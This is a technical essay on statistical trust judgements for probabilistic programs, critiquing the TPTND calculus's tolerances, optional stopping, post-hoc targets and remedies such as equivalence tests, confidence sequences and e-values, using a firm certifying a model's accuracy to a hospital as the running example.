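Their main theorem about confidence is that f(n) approaches 1 as n grows if P gives the program's actual output probabilities. The proof uses the strong law of large numbers. Under this law, if someone repeats an experiment independently forever, then with probability 1 the frequency of each result converges to that result's probability. So for any tolerance greater than zero, the frequencies eventually stay within that tolerance of the target. For a single series that keeps growing, this also implies that the verdict eventually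 stays True, though the tester can't learn from the law when that has happened.

The verdict can change as the runs accumulate, and more runs do not always make a fair coin more likely to pass. With a tolerance of ¼, the probability that it passes is 0.875 after four tosses but drops to 0.625 after five, because only two or three heads are then close enough. Genco and Primiero wrongly conclude that more tosses always give a greater probability, based on their calculations for 4, 8 and 12 tosses, where it rises from 0.875 to 0.93 and then to 0.96.

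The theorem covers programs that match their target, but confidence can also approach 1 for programs that don't. A coin with a 0.54 probability of heads differs from a fair target by 0.04, which is within the tolerance, so its confidence approaches 1. A coin with a probability of 0.6 is outside the tolerance, and its confidence approaches 0. Two of the paper's dice examples use a tolerance of exactly zero, which makes a pass less likely as the number of throws grows. A fair die shows exactly as many even as odd numbers in about 25 per cent of experiments with ten throws, but in only 8 per cent of those with a hundred.

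Calculating f for the firm's model by this method requires a description of all the model's random choices. `Trust?` doesn't need that description, because it uses only outputs. Genco and Primiero saw no real obstacle to including black boxes formally but left the work for later. *A Strongly Normalising System of Dependent Types* (Genco 2024) represents an opaque program by a constant called an oracle. A function supplies the oracle's outputs, which can depend on the whole program in which the oracle occurs. Ten calls to one oracle can therefore give related answers, as they might if the system learned from earlier calls. This makes the description more realistic, but ten copies are no longer guaranteed to be ten independent runs.

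### Two defaults for small samples

`Trust?` compares the gap with a fixed number, whereas in most of the TPTND examples the test is whether the intended probability lies in a 95 per cent exact binomial interval. The choice of test matters most when there are few runs. The table applies both tests to a coin whose intended probability of heads is 0.5, with a fixed tolerance of 0.1, and gives the probability that a fair coin passes.

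| Tosses | Heads that pass, fixed tolerance | Fair coin passes | Heads that pass, exact interval | Fair coin passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 to 2 | 1 |
| 3 | none | 0 | 0 to 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.38 | 0 to 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 or 3 | 0.63 | 0 to 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.31 | 1 to 5 | 0.97 |

With the fixed tolerance, no coin can pass after one toss or three. One toss gives a frequency of 0 or 1, which is 0.5 from the target. Three tosses can come no closer than 1/3 or 2/3, a gap of about 0.17. A pass is possible with any other number of tosses, since an even number can split equally and an odd number from five upwards can come within 0.1 of a half.

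With the exact interval, no coin can fail in the first five tosses, even if they all land the same way. A fair coin lands heads five times in a row with probability 1/32, or about 0.031, which is above the 0.025 that the interval allows on each side. Six heads in a row have probability 1/64, or about 0.016, which is low enough for a failure. The interval's lower limit is 0.478, just below a half, after five heads in five tosses, and 0.541 after six in six.

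So a fair coin is sure to fail the fixed-tolerance test after one toss, and a coin with two heads is sure to pass the interval test after five. Both results are due mostly to the small number of tosses. When there is too little evidence, the fixed-tolerance test tends to give False and the interval test tends to give True.

The firm's ten answers passed the interval test against a target of 0.9, but they fail with a fixed tolerance of 0.1. A firm that wants to sell the model therefore has a reason to prefer the interval, while a hospital worried about a weak model has a reason to prefer the fixed tolerance.

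The type of a `Trust?` program allows only one number as the tolerance. A programmer could choose a suitable number for each n. For a fair target, this could reproduce the interval test exactly, because heads and tails are symmetrical. For a target of 0.9, it generally could not, because the interval is lopsided.

### An if-statement that runs a test

Phone app programmers had already met a version of this problem. An app tests a yes-or-no condition on a rough estimate, then treats the result as certain. *Uncertain&lt;T&gt;* (Bornholt, Mytkowicz and McKinley, 2013), a technical report that led to a 2014 conference paper, gives the example of GPS data that show someone walking at 59 miles per hour.

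The talk slides *Programming Uncertain &lt;T&gt;hings*, by McKinley, Bornholt and colleagues, show code that could produce such a speed. It reads the phone's position, waits five seconds, reads it again and divides the distance by five. Each position may be slightly wrong, which makes the speed wrong too. If the two readings are off by ten metres in opposite directions, the speed can be wrong by about 9 miles per hour, roughly three times a normal walking pace. In a short paper with the same title as the 2013 report, Bornholt notes that such bugs come and go at random, which makes them hard to reproduce.

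Their solution is a new type, `Uncertain<T>`. A variable of this type represents a range of possible values and their probabilities instead of a single value. Comparing an uncertain speed with a speed limit then gives the probability that the speed is above the limit. An if-statement must still take one branch, so the program draws samples and runs a hypothesis test to decide whether that probability is high enough. It decides how many samples to draw as it goes along, so it needs a sequential test. Bornholt and colleagues want programmers to ask "are you speeding with high probability" instead of "are you speeding?"

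Putting the test in an if-statement lets a programmer use it without thinking much about statistics, while `Trust?` makes the test explicit and shows its target and tolerance in a type. An if-statement on uncertain data also concerns only one event, such as speeding, and a higher probability always favours "yes". `Trust?` tests whether a program's outputs follow a whole distribution, so an output can be too frequent as well as too rare.

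The idea seems to have spread mainly through libraries, which programmers can add to an existing language. The original design was for Microsoft's language C#. In 2025, Mattt presented a version for Apple's language Swift in an article on the programming site NSHipster. The blog post *Uncertain⟨T⟩* quotes his explanation that comparing two uncertain values in this version returns an `Uncertain<Bool>`, not a plain true or false. No major language appears to have built in the type.

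### Recording a test and performing one

Logicians can also record trust without running a check. *Computational trust as intuitionistic knowledge* (2026) has a rule that takes a term t that verifies a proposition and forms the term `trust(t)`, which expresses only that t has a verification. `Trust?` instead has to run the check before there is anything to record. Genco and Primiero would like to add an operator that declares a program trustworthy, with its own deduction rules. Genco takes a step in that direction with a trustworthiness predicate, a statement about a program that can be used in reasoning within the type system.

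A TPTND derivation that the hospital receives contains the firm's ten marks, and checking it gives the same result every time. If the hospital instead receives a `Trust?` program, which contains no marks, and has access to the model and the marking procedure, it can run the program and get ten fresh answers that the firm has had no chance to alter.

But each run of the program can give a different verdict. If the model's true accuracy is 0.9 and the tolerance is 0.1, the test returns True with probability 0.93. Two hospitals that each ran it once would get different verdicts about 13 per cent of the time, even if neither made a mistake.

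The firm could send the steps of its own run along with the program, as in the coin example. A machine could then check that each line follows from the one before. But the rules allow `{½h, ½t}` to become either h or t, so a list of invented tosses would pass that check, as invented marks would in TPTND.

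## What passing the test shows, and how many runs it takes

Even if all ten of the firm's marks are genuine and every step of the derivation is valid, Trust means only that the ten runs have not refuted the target. The exact 95 per cent interval for the firm's seven right answers is 0.35 to 0.93, which contains both the target of 0.9 and a much lower target of 0.4. The firm could therefore use the same marks to derive Trust, without contradiction, against a context in which an answer is right with probability 0.9 and against one in which that probability is 0.4.

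### What ten runs can rule out

With ten runs and a target of 0.9, the interval test passes any model that gets at least seven answers right. For a model whose true accuracy is only 0.7, the binomial formula gives the probabilities of seven, eight, nine and ten right answers, which add up to the probability of a pass:

0.267 + 0.233 + 0.121 + 0.028 ≈ 0.65.

With a hundred runs, a model passes the test if it gets between 84 and 95 answers right. The table gives the probability of passing for models of different quality.

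| True accuracy | Passes with 10 runs | Passes with 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | under 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 38% | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 65% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 88% | 19% |
| 0.85 | 95% | 67% |
| 0.9 (the target) | 99% | 96% |
| 0.95 | over 99% | 56% |
| 0.99 | over 99% | 0.3% |

The power of a test is the probability that it fails a process that misses its target. For a process with an accuracy of 0.7, the power is 35 per cent with ten runs and 99.9 per cent with a hundred. But even with a hundred runs, a model that makes twice as many mistakes as the firm intended has about a one in five chance of passing.

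D'Asaro and colleagues grant that a tolerance taken from a 95 per cent interval can make an untrustworthy process pass as trustworthy, or a trustworthy one fail. They call the probability "very small" and add that a larger sample can make it as small as one likes. A 65 per cent chance of a false pass is not small, though it does shrink with more runs. But even with a very large sample, a model that matches its target still fails about 5 per cent of the time. In the example, this false-alarm rate rises from 1.3 per cent with ten runs to 4.4 per cent with a hundred.

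### Models that fail for being too good

The last rows of the table show that, with a hundred runs, a model that is right 95 per cent of the time is less likely to pass than one that is right 85 per cent of the time, which is odd for a test of trustworthiness. If the model gets 96 answers right, the exact interval runs from 0.901 to 0.989. Its lower end is just above the target, so the firm has to derive UTrust. A model that never makes a mistake is certain to fail with 36 or more runs.

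This happens because the trust rule depends only on the size of the gap |a − f|, not its direction. That is right for a die, where too many fives are as suspicious as too few, but the hospital would not object to more right answers than expected.

A one-sided test fails the model only if it gets too few answers right, so good models no longer fail for scoring too high. With a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent, the pass mark is 85 out of a hundred, and 96 right answers pass. But a pass is no stronger as evidence than before. The pass mark for ten runs is still seven, so a model with an accuracy of 0.7 passes just as often.

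To get stronger evidence, the tester can reverse the starting assumption, taking the accuracy to be 0.9 or lower, and pass the model only if the data refute that. At the 5 per cent level, this takes at least 96 right answers in a hundred, a score for which the two-sided rule gives UTrust. Ten runs can never be enough, since a model with an accuracy of exactly 0.9 gets all ten right about 35 per cent of the time. The minimum is 29 runs without a mistake.

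A model that is exactly as good as the firm intended would pass this stricter test only 2 per cent of the time. The firm would do better to claim a little less than it aims for. To show an accuracy above 0.8, it needs at least 87 right answers out of 100, and a model with an accuracy of 0.9 reaches that about 88 per cent of the time.

### Choosing the tolerance

The trust rule's tolerance depends only on the number of runs, which doesn't match the intervals in the paper's examples. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because once the target and number of runs are set, a tester can list the passing scores before the first run, such as 7 to 10 out of ten or 84 to 95 out of a hundred. A checker could store that list and so handle the lopsided interval without difficulty.

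A tolerance that really depends only on n comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a frequency is likely to stray from the true probability p:

P(|f − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²).

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, credit the version for yes-or-no results to Okamoto, who proved it in 1959. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives

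ε(n) = √(ln 40 / 2n).

The margin is 0.43 for ten runs and 0.14 for a hundred. Solving for n gives the number of runs needed for a chosen margin. For a margin of 0.05, n is ln 40 / (2 × 0.05²) = 737.8, so 738 runs are enough to place the frequency within 0.05 of the true probability with 95 per cent confidence. Narrowing the margin to 0.01 at the same confidence takes 18,445 runs, while raising the confidence to 99 per cent with the 0.05 margin takes only 1,060.

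The formula has to hold for every possible accuracy, so it requires more runs than necessary. Budde and colleagues criticise its widespread use for this reason. With the exact interval, about 400 runs achieve the same margin even in the worst case, a frequency of one half. As a trust rule for ten runs, the Hoeffding tolerance would be very lenient. Five right answers would pass against a target of 0.9, so a model that was right half the time would pass 62 per cent of the time.

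Many evaluations are too small for this precision. Bowyer and colleagues' list of current tests includes a mathematics exam with 15 problems and a set of 75 machine-learning competitions. The same formula gives margins of 0.35 for the exam and 0.16 for the competitions.

All of these tolerances shrink as n grows, because they allow only for chance. With enough runs, a test that uses them will detect any departure from the target, even one too small to matter. For example, a model with an accuracy of 0.901 would fail the two-sided test against 0.9 about nine times in ten after a million runs. A fixed tolerance, like the one in `Trust?`, is the largest departure the user will accept, and it makes no allowance for chance.

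### Requiring evidence of closeness

An equivalence test uses both quantities. The tester chooses a margin m, the largest departure from the target that would not matter. The test assumes that the process lies outside this margin, and the process passes only if the data refute the assumption. With a tolerance for chance such as Hoeffding's, the side condition of the trust rule would become

|a − f| ≤ m − ε(n).

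Changing the sign reverses the effect of a small sample. Under the original rule, fewer runs mean a larger ε(n), which makes the test easier to pass. Under the changed rule, a larger ε(n) reduces the allowed gap, and if ε(n) is larger than m, no result can pass. A firm with too little data would then have a reason to collect more.

Such evidence takes many runs. With a margin of 0.05 and 738 runs, the allowance for chance error equals the whole margin, so the firm could not pass if the observed frequency differed at all from the target. It would need 2,952 runs to pass with a frequency 0.025 away from the target.

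Exact binomial calculations reduce the number of runs needed, but the test can still take hundreds. Suppose the firm wants to show that its model's accuracy lies between 0.85 and 0.95, with a 5 per cent error rate at each end. In a hundred runs, it needs at least 92 right answers to rule out 0.85 and at most 90 to rule out 0.95, so no score can rule out both. It takes roughly 400 runs for a model with an accuracy of exactly 0.9 to pass close to nine times in ten.

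The rule for UTrust would also need to change. If its side condition remained the opposite of the one for Trust, an equivalence test would give UTrust to every process that had not yet passed, including one with only ten runs. Adding a third outcome would avoid this. A process would get Trust if its whole interval lies within the margin, UTrust if the whole interval lies outside it, and no verdict if the interval lies partly inside. The firm's interval of 0.35 to 0.93 lies partly inside the range from 0.85 to 0.95, so its ten answers would lead to no verdict.

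One of the methods in PRISM, a software tool for checking probabilistic systems, already works this way. It can decide whether a probability is above a threshold only if the threshold lies outside the interval around the estimate.

### The indifference region

PRISM also offers a test that always reaches a verdict but gives no guarantee for borderline cases. The idea comes from statistical model checking, which decides whether a system meets a probabilistic requirement by running it many times. In *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, Younes and Simmons wanted to keep the rate of false alarms at or below α and the rate of false passes at or below β.

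No test can keep both error rates low at a single sharp threshold. Suppose a model should pass if its accuracy is at least 0.85 and fail if it is lower. A model at exactly 0.85 must pass at least 95 per cent of the time, and a model at 0.8499 must pass at most 5 per cent of the time. But the probability of a pass changes smoothly with the accuracy, so it can't drop from 95 to 5 per cent over such a small step. The solution is to relax the test, as *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) explains.

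Younes and Simmons center an indifference region of width 2δ on the threshold θ. The user accepts either verdict if the true probability falls inside this region. If it is at least θ + δ or at most θ − δ, the test must give the right verdict, within the chosen error rates. With θ = 0.85 and δ = 0.05, a model with a true probability of 0.9 or higher should pass, and one at 0.8 or lower should fail.

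The simplest procedure fixes the number of runs and a pass mark in advance. For this example, 135 runs with a pass mark of 116 keep both error rates just below 5 per cent. A model at 0.85, in the middle of the region, passes a little less than half the time.

Legay and Delahaye note that there is usually no formula for the smallest suitable plan, so a computer has to search for it. The number of runs grows roughly with the inverse square of the region's size, although they describe it as linear. To distinguish 0.9 from 0.85 instead of from 0.8, the firm would need about 470 runs.

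Younes and Simmons also use Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which sets no fixed number of runs. After each run, the test computes the ratio between the probabilities of the results so far at the lower accuracy and at the higher one, and it stops when the ratio is large or small enough. According to Legay and Delahaye, it needs fewer runs than a fixed plan, except in some cases. Both papers put the probability at the lower accuracy on top of the ratio but accept the higher accuracy when the ratio is large, so a programmer who copied the rule from either one would pass the bad models and fail the good ones.

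The 5 per cent error rate is the probability of a wrong verdict given a model's true quality, but the hospital might read it as a 95 per cent chance that a certified model is good. Younes and Simmons invite this misreading. They define α and β correctly, as probabilities of a verdict given the true state of the system, but then state their guarantees as probabilities of the true state given the verdict. These probabilities can differ widely. If nine in ten models on the market have an accuracy of 0.8 and the rest have 0.9, about 32 per cent of the models that pass the 135-run test will be bad.

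An indifference region also requires a tester who can order more runs. Legay and Delahaye point out that if the results are already fixed, the tester can't choose a sample size to achieve the target error rates. A hospital is in this position if it receives ten marks from the firm and cannot run the model.

### One failure in a million

A pass is weakest as evidence when the intended probability of failure is tiny. Suppose the firm's target is one dangerous answer in a million, and ten runs produce none. The exact interval for zero failures in ten runs is 0 to 0.31. That includes one in a million, so the interval form of the trust rule gives Trust. A model that gave a dangerous answer once in every twenty runs would get the same verdict 60 per cent of the time.

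To demonstrate a low failure rate, the firm has to rule out the higher ones. If the failure rate is q, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − q)^n, which for small q is close to exp(−nq). The largest q that the data do not refute at the 5 per cent level is the one for which this equals 0.05:

q = −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3/n.

300 clean runs support a claim of at most one failure in a hundred, and 3,000 support a claim of at most one in a thousand. For one in a million, the firm needs about three million clean runs. If one of those runs fails, it needs about 4.7 million runs in total.

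To be likely to pass, the model also has to fail much less often than the claim states. With a failure rate of exactly one in a million, it has only a 5 per cent chance of completing three million runs without a failure. For a 95 per cent chance, its failure rate would have to be about one in 58 million. Testing alone can therefore support a claim about ordinary accuracy with a moderate number of runs, but for very rare failures the firm would normally need some other source of assurance.

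### Which interval to use

The choice of interval alone can determine whether the model passes. The table applies four kinds of 95 per cent interval to the firm's ten runs and its target of 0.9. In each case, the model passes if the target lies inside the interval around its score. The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

| Interval | For 7 right answers | Scores that pass | Model at 0.9 fails | Model at 0.7 passes |
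|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.35 to 0.93 | 7 to 10 | 1% | 65% |
| Wilson | 0.40 to 0.89 | 8 to 10 | 7% | 38% |
| Bayesian | 0.39 to 0.89 | 8 to 10 | 7% | 38% |
| Textbook approximation | 0.42 to 0.98 | 6 to 9 | 35% | 82% |

Under the textbook approximation, absurdly, six right answers pass here and ten fail, because the interval for a perfect score has no width. Yet D'Asaro and colleagues mention it as one possible source of ε(n). The approximation is still somewhat unreliable with a hundred questions. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations of that size with known accuracies, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 per cent of the time.

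They recommend the Wilson interval, which is an improved approximation, or the Bayesian one. Either would turn the firm's Trust into UTrust. Budde and colleagues, on the other hand, reject the plain Wilson interval as unsound and accept the exact one. (They also accept a version of Wilson with a correction that widens it.)

Bowyer and colleagues drew the accuracies for their main simulations evenly from between 0 and 1, so they measured how often, on average, an interval contains the true accuracy. Budde and colleagues require the interval to contain it often enough for every possible accuracy. The Wilson interval does well on average but badly at some accuracies. If a model's true accuracy is 0.983, the Wilson interval for ten runs contains it only 84 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for the exact interval.

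For a researcher who reports error bars on many models, the average is a sensible standard, and the exact interval is needlessly wide. But a certificate covers one process whose accuracy is unknown. If its stated false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, that rate should hold whatever the accuracy is, which favours the exact interval. The exact interval also lets through more false passes, as the table shows. The remedy is to make more runs or require evidence of closeness, because a narrower interval would break the guarantee without making up for the shortage of data.

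None of these four intervals accounts for groups of related questions. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. So a firm with grouped questions can't use the number of marks as n in the formulas above.

### Six faces, six tests

The trust rule checks one output type at a time. This makes no difference for the firm's model, because the share of right answers determines the share of wrong ones, but it matters for a die, where the share of one face doesn't determine the shares of the others.

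D'Asaro and colleagues add twenty throws to their suspicious die, bringing the total to eight 5s in thirty throws. The exact interval for the probability of a 5 runs from 0.12 to 0.46 and contains the fair value of 1/6, so they conclude that they now trust the die "to be extracted from the transparent and fair distribution". But the test counts only 5s, so the verdict would be the same if the die had never shown a 6. Passing is weak evidence even about the 5s, since a die that shows a 5 with probability 0.3, nearly twice the fair value, passes the same test 59 per cent of the time.

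When a tester checks all six faces, each derivation can produce a false alarm. With sixty throws, a face passes if it turns up between 5 and 16 times. A fair die fails on any given face 3.7 per cent of the time, but it fails on at least one of the six about 20 per cent of the time. To keep the overall rate below 5 per cent, the tester can allow each face a sixth of that. A face then passes if it turns up between 3 and 18 times, and a fair die fails on at least one face less than 3 per cent of the time. But a face with a true probability of 0.3 now passes its own test more than half the time, up from about a third.

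Younes and Simmons instead divide the allowance for false passes among the parts of a requirement when all the parts must hold. This follows from their reversed probabilities. When every part has to pass, the false alarms add up. A bad die can pass as a whole only if it passes the test for a face that is wrong, and the other five tests cannot make that more likely.

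## Testing again, and choosing the target after seeing the data

The TPTND paper's suspicious die failed after five 5s in ten throws, but passed once the rule *update* had added twenty more throws with three 5s. D'Asaro and colleagues remark that things may obviously change as new evidence comes in. But the first verdict does not go away, because the tester can still derive both of these:

```
Γ, Δ ⊢ UTrust(u_10 : 5_1/2)
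Γ, Δ ⊢ Trust(u_30 : 5_8/30)
```

The two judgements don't contradict each other, since each refers to its own sample. The last twenty throws on their own support a third judgement, which is Trust, because three 5s in twenty throws have an exact interval of 0.03 to 0.38, which contains 1/6.

The calculus has no rule for deciding which judgement counts. *Update* lets a tester pool two samples but does not require it, and *sampling* does not require every run to be included. Someone selling the die can show a buyer the judgement about thirty throws, someone who lost money on it can show the one about ten, and both derivations would pass a checker.

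### Stopping at a welcome verdict

A firm that may stop testing whenever it likes can get Trust from a single run, even if its model's answer is wrong. The exact interval for no right answers in one run is 0 to 0.975, which contains the target of 0.9, so the firm can derive `Trust(m_1 : right_0)`. A second wrong answer would lower the upper end to 0.84 and change the verdict to UTrust, but the firm can avoid this by stopping after the first run.

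Even if the hospital insists on ten runs, the firm can test several batches of ten and show only one that passes. A model with an accuracy of 0.6 has a 38 per cent chance of passing on any one batch. Its chance of passing at least once is 76 per cent with three batches and 91 per cent with five. Pooling the batches would remove most of this advantage. If the firm had to add a second batch to a failed first one and test all twenty answers together, the model's overall chance of passing would rise only from 38 to about 40 per cent.

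A rival who wants the model to fail has the opposite strategy, which is to test after every few runs and stop at the first UTrust. Each test of a perfect process has a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent, and the rival gets many attempts. In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how these chances add up. For normally distributed data and equally spaced looks at the 5 per cent level, the results were:

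| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |

The chances rise more slowly than they would for independent tests because each look reuses the earlier data.

The firm can exploit the same effect if the hospital adopts a stricter rule, under which a model passes only when the data refute a low accuracy. If the firm checks after every run and stops at the first refutation, its chance of a false pass rises in the way Armitage and colleagues describe.

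With unlimited looks, a false alarm is certain. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which Aleksandr Khinchin proved for coin tosses in 1924. The law describes how far the frequency of an output strays from its true probability p in an endless series of independent runs. With probability 1, the frequency comes arbitrarily close, infinitely often, to a distance of

√(2 × p(1 − p) × ln ln n / n)

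from p, and beyond some point it never goes noticeably further. A 95 per cent interval reaches about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) to each side. The two expressions differ only in their first factor, which is constant for the interval but keeps growing in Khinchin's law. It overtakes 1.96 at about 920 runs. So a model whose accuracy is exactly 0.9 leaves the 95 per cent band again and again, forever. It also keeps coming back, which means that its verdict never settles.

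### The progress theorem

A theorem that D'Asaro and colleagues call Progress seems to imply the opposite. They explain that, after enough runs, a process will be identified as trustworthy or remain untrustworthy. Their proof compares the process's actual probability, b, with the intended probability, a. If the gap is at most ε(n), the law of large numbers brings the frequency close to b, so some larger sample must give Trust, and if the gap is greater than ε(n), some larger sample must give UTrust.

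The argument works if the tolerance stays fixed while the runs accumulate, as it does for `Trust?`. The verdict then eventually stops changing for every process except one exactly on the edge of the tolerance, where it keeps switching.

But for a sample of n + m runs, the trust rule uses the tolerance ε(n + m), and in most of the paper's examples the tolerance shrinks as the sample grows. The Hoeffding tolerance, for example, is 0.43 for ten runs. A model that is right half the time has a gap of 0.4 from the target, so the theorem implies that it will eventually get Trust. If it gets only four of its first ten answers right, the result is UTrust. Three more right answers in a row would change the result to Trust. Otherwise, the tolerance soon becomes smaller than the gap, and in about four out of five series that start with four right answers in ten, the model never gets Trust.

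One could read the theorem as the weaker claim that some possible series of further runs leads to Trust. That claim is true, but it holds even for a model that is right once in a hundred times, since the model could have a very long lucky streak.

### A target taken from the data

A tester can also choose the target after seeing the frequency, and TPTND has a rule that does this in one step. *Contraction* applies to a context that lists several possible probabilities for one output, or the whole range from 0 to 1, and replaces them with one value. D'Asaro and colleagues allow any function to pick the value, and suggest maximum likelihood, which picks the probability that makes the observed data most likely. If a die of unknown bias shows four 6s in ten throws, contraction with maximum likelihood sets the probability of a 6 to 0.4.

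(Their formula for the likelihood is correct only if f stands for the number of outputs. Elsewhere in the paper it stands for the frequency, so a programmer who copied the formula literally would get 0.04.)

The probability that makes an observed frequency most likely is always that frequency. A tester who applies contraction and then the trust rule therefore compares the observed frequency with itself. The gap is zero, so every process passes at any tolerance. The firm's seven right answers out of ten would pass against a target of 0.7, and ten wrong answers would pass against a target of 0.

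The paper's own example uses a coin that lands heads once in ten tosses. The exact interval is 0.0025 to 0.445. It excludes 0.5, so the coin gets UTrust as a fair coin. D'Asaro and colleagues then "decide to assume" that the coin lands heads with probability 0.3, obtain this value by contraction, and derive

`x : H_0.3 ⊢ Trust(c_10 : H_1/10)`.

The value of 0.3 is not even the most likely one, which would be 0.1. Any value inside the interval would have served.

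The judgement shows the new target to the left of ⊢, so a casino that needs a fair coin can see that nobody has approved this one as fair. But the judgement looks exactly like one from a tester who had announced 0.3 before the first toss. The two deserve different treatment, because the ten tosses could have refuted a target announced in advance but not one chosen to fit them.

A checker could refuse any target that depends on contraction, which would be easy to program because each derivation records its rules. This would stop only a careless tester, since a determined one could look at the data and then type in 0.3 with the rule *extend*, and the derivation would not show that the data had influenced the choice. To prevent this, the hospital would have to set the target itself or have the firm deposit it with someone before testing.

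A better remedy is to collect new data. The tester can use the first ten tosses to choose a target in any way, as long as the verdict depends only on a second set of tosses. The choice of target greatly affects how easy the test is to pass. A fair coin would pass 17 per cent of the time with a target of 0.1, which allows up to three heads in ten new tosses, and 83 per cent of the time with a target of 0.3, which allows up to six.

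### A tolerance for every look

A *confidence sequence* corrects for optional stopping and fits the trust rule without any change to the calculus. It is a series of intervals, one for each number of runs, built so that all of them contain the true probability simultaneously with a stated confidence. An ordinary 95 per cent interval has its stated confidence only for one sample size fixed in advance.

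Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple version. The tester divides the 5 per cent allowance for false alarms among all possible sample sizes and gives the sample of size n the share 0.05/(n(n + 1)). The shares are 0.025, 0.0083, 0.0042 and so on, and they add up to exactly 0.05. Putting each share into the inequality gives

ε(n) = √(ln(40 × n(n + 1)) / 2n).

| Runs | Tolerance for one look | Tolerance for every look |
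|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.094 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.033 |

With the tolerances in the last column, a process that matches its target has at least a 95 per cent chance of never getting UTrust, even if a rival checks after every run. These tolerances also make a strong form of the progress theorem true. The shares have a finite sum, so a process that matches its target leaves the band only finitely many times and eventually gets Trust for good. A process that differs from its target eventually gets UTrust for good, because the tolerance still shrinks to zero.

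But the wider band makes it easier for a bad model to pass. With ten runs and a target of 0.9, a model would pass with only three right answers. The wider band protects the firm from a rival who keeps checking the results, but the hospital needs protection from a firm that does so.

### Betting against a weak model

Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, gives both sides some protection. Suppose the hospital wants to distinguish a model with 0.9 accuracy from one with 0.8, with error rates of about 5 per cent. The test tracks the probability of the results so far at 0.9 accuracy divided by their probability at 0.8. This ratio starts at 1. Each right answer multiplies it by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Testing continues until the ratio reaches 19, when the model passes, or drops to 1/19, when it fails.

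For the firm's seven right and three wrong answers, the ratio is

1.125^7 × 0.5^3 ≈ 0.29.

This slightly favours the weaker accuracy but is still far from 1/19, so the test has not reached a verdict. Twenty-five right answers in a row from the start would have passed the model, and five wrong ones would have failed it. By Wald's approximation, the test needs about 72 runs on average for a model with accuracy 0.9 and about 60 for a model with accuracy 0.8. The fixed plan for the same two accuracies needed 135.

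The same ratio can be read as a gambler's capital. The gambler starts with 1 and, before each answer, bets that the model's accuracy is above 0.8. A correct answer multiplies the capital by 1.125 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.5. If the accuracy is exactly 0.8, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1. If the accuracy is lower, the gambler loses on average. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler who starts with 1, makes only fair or losing bets and never goes into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. A capital of 20 is therefore evidence at the 5 per cent level against an accuracy of 0.8 or less, no matter when the gambler decides to stop.

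Statisticians call such a capital an *e-value*, a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. A test that rejects the hypothesis when the capital reaches 20 is anytime-valid, meaning that its error rate holds for every stopping rule.

A firm could use this test to show that its model's accuracy is above 0.8. It may check after every answer and stop as soon as the capital reaches 20, which takes 26 right answers in a row or a longer series with some mistakes. Each wrong answer halves the capital, and the model needs about six right ones to make up for it. A model with an accuracy of 0.9 reaches 20 after a little over 80 answers on average. A model with an accuracy of 0.8 or below has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching it, however long the firm keeps testing.

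For the die, the tester may not have a particular bias in mind. The gambler can then spread the starting capital evenly over all possible probabilities of a 5. After n throws with k 5s, this capital is

1 / ((n + 1) × P(k)),

where P(k) is the binomial probability of exactly k 5s with a fair die. Five 5s in ten throws have probability 0.0130, which gives 1/(11 × 0.0130) ≈ 7. Eight in thirty have probability 0.0631, which gives about 0.5. The capital is below 20 at both looks, so this test would not have rejected the die after ten throws, and there would have been no verdict to reverse after thirty. Six 5s in the first ten would have raised the capital to 42 and led to a rejection.

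The freedom to stop at any time makes the conclusions less precise. For 90 right answers in 100 runs, the exact interval is 0.82 to 0.95. The even-spread bet gives a wider interval, 0.77 to 0.97, which contains all the accuracies against which the capital is below 20.

This kind of test would suit a proof rule well. In both examples the capital depends only on the hypothesis, the number of runs and the frequency, so a checker could recalculate it from the trust rule's existing premises. The certificate would no longer have to state why the tester stopped. It would still have to include every run from the first, because a firm that abandons a losing bet and starts again with fresh capital gets another 5 per cent chance.

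### Keeping a record of the tests

Readers can detect a restarted test only if someone counts the attempts. TPTND has no way to record this count, but belief Hoare logic makes it part of a program's state. *Sound and Relatively Complete Belief Hoare Logic for Statistical Hypothesis Testing Programs* gives each combination of a test and a dataset its own counter. Running the test on that dataset increases the counter by one, and no other command can change it. Together, the counters form the test history. A later test may weaken an earlier conclusion, but it cannot remove the earlier test from this history.

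In the logic, believing a hypothesis at level 0.05 on the basis of a test means knowing that at least one of three things is true: the hypothesis holds, the sample is unrepresentative by chance, or the data do not meet the test's requirements.

The level is a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as the observed data if there is no effect. One rule lets the analyst use a test's p-value directly if the history contains only that test. If it contains two tests, other rules apply. The paper's example compares a new blood-pressure drug with two older ones. To show that the new drug differs from at least one of them, the analyst uses the rule for "or", which adds the two p-values. If these are 0.03 and 0.04, the combined level is at most 0.07, so the analyst cannot claim significance at the 5 per cent level, even though each comparison would reach it alone.

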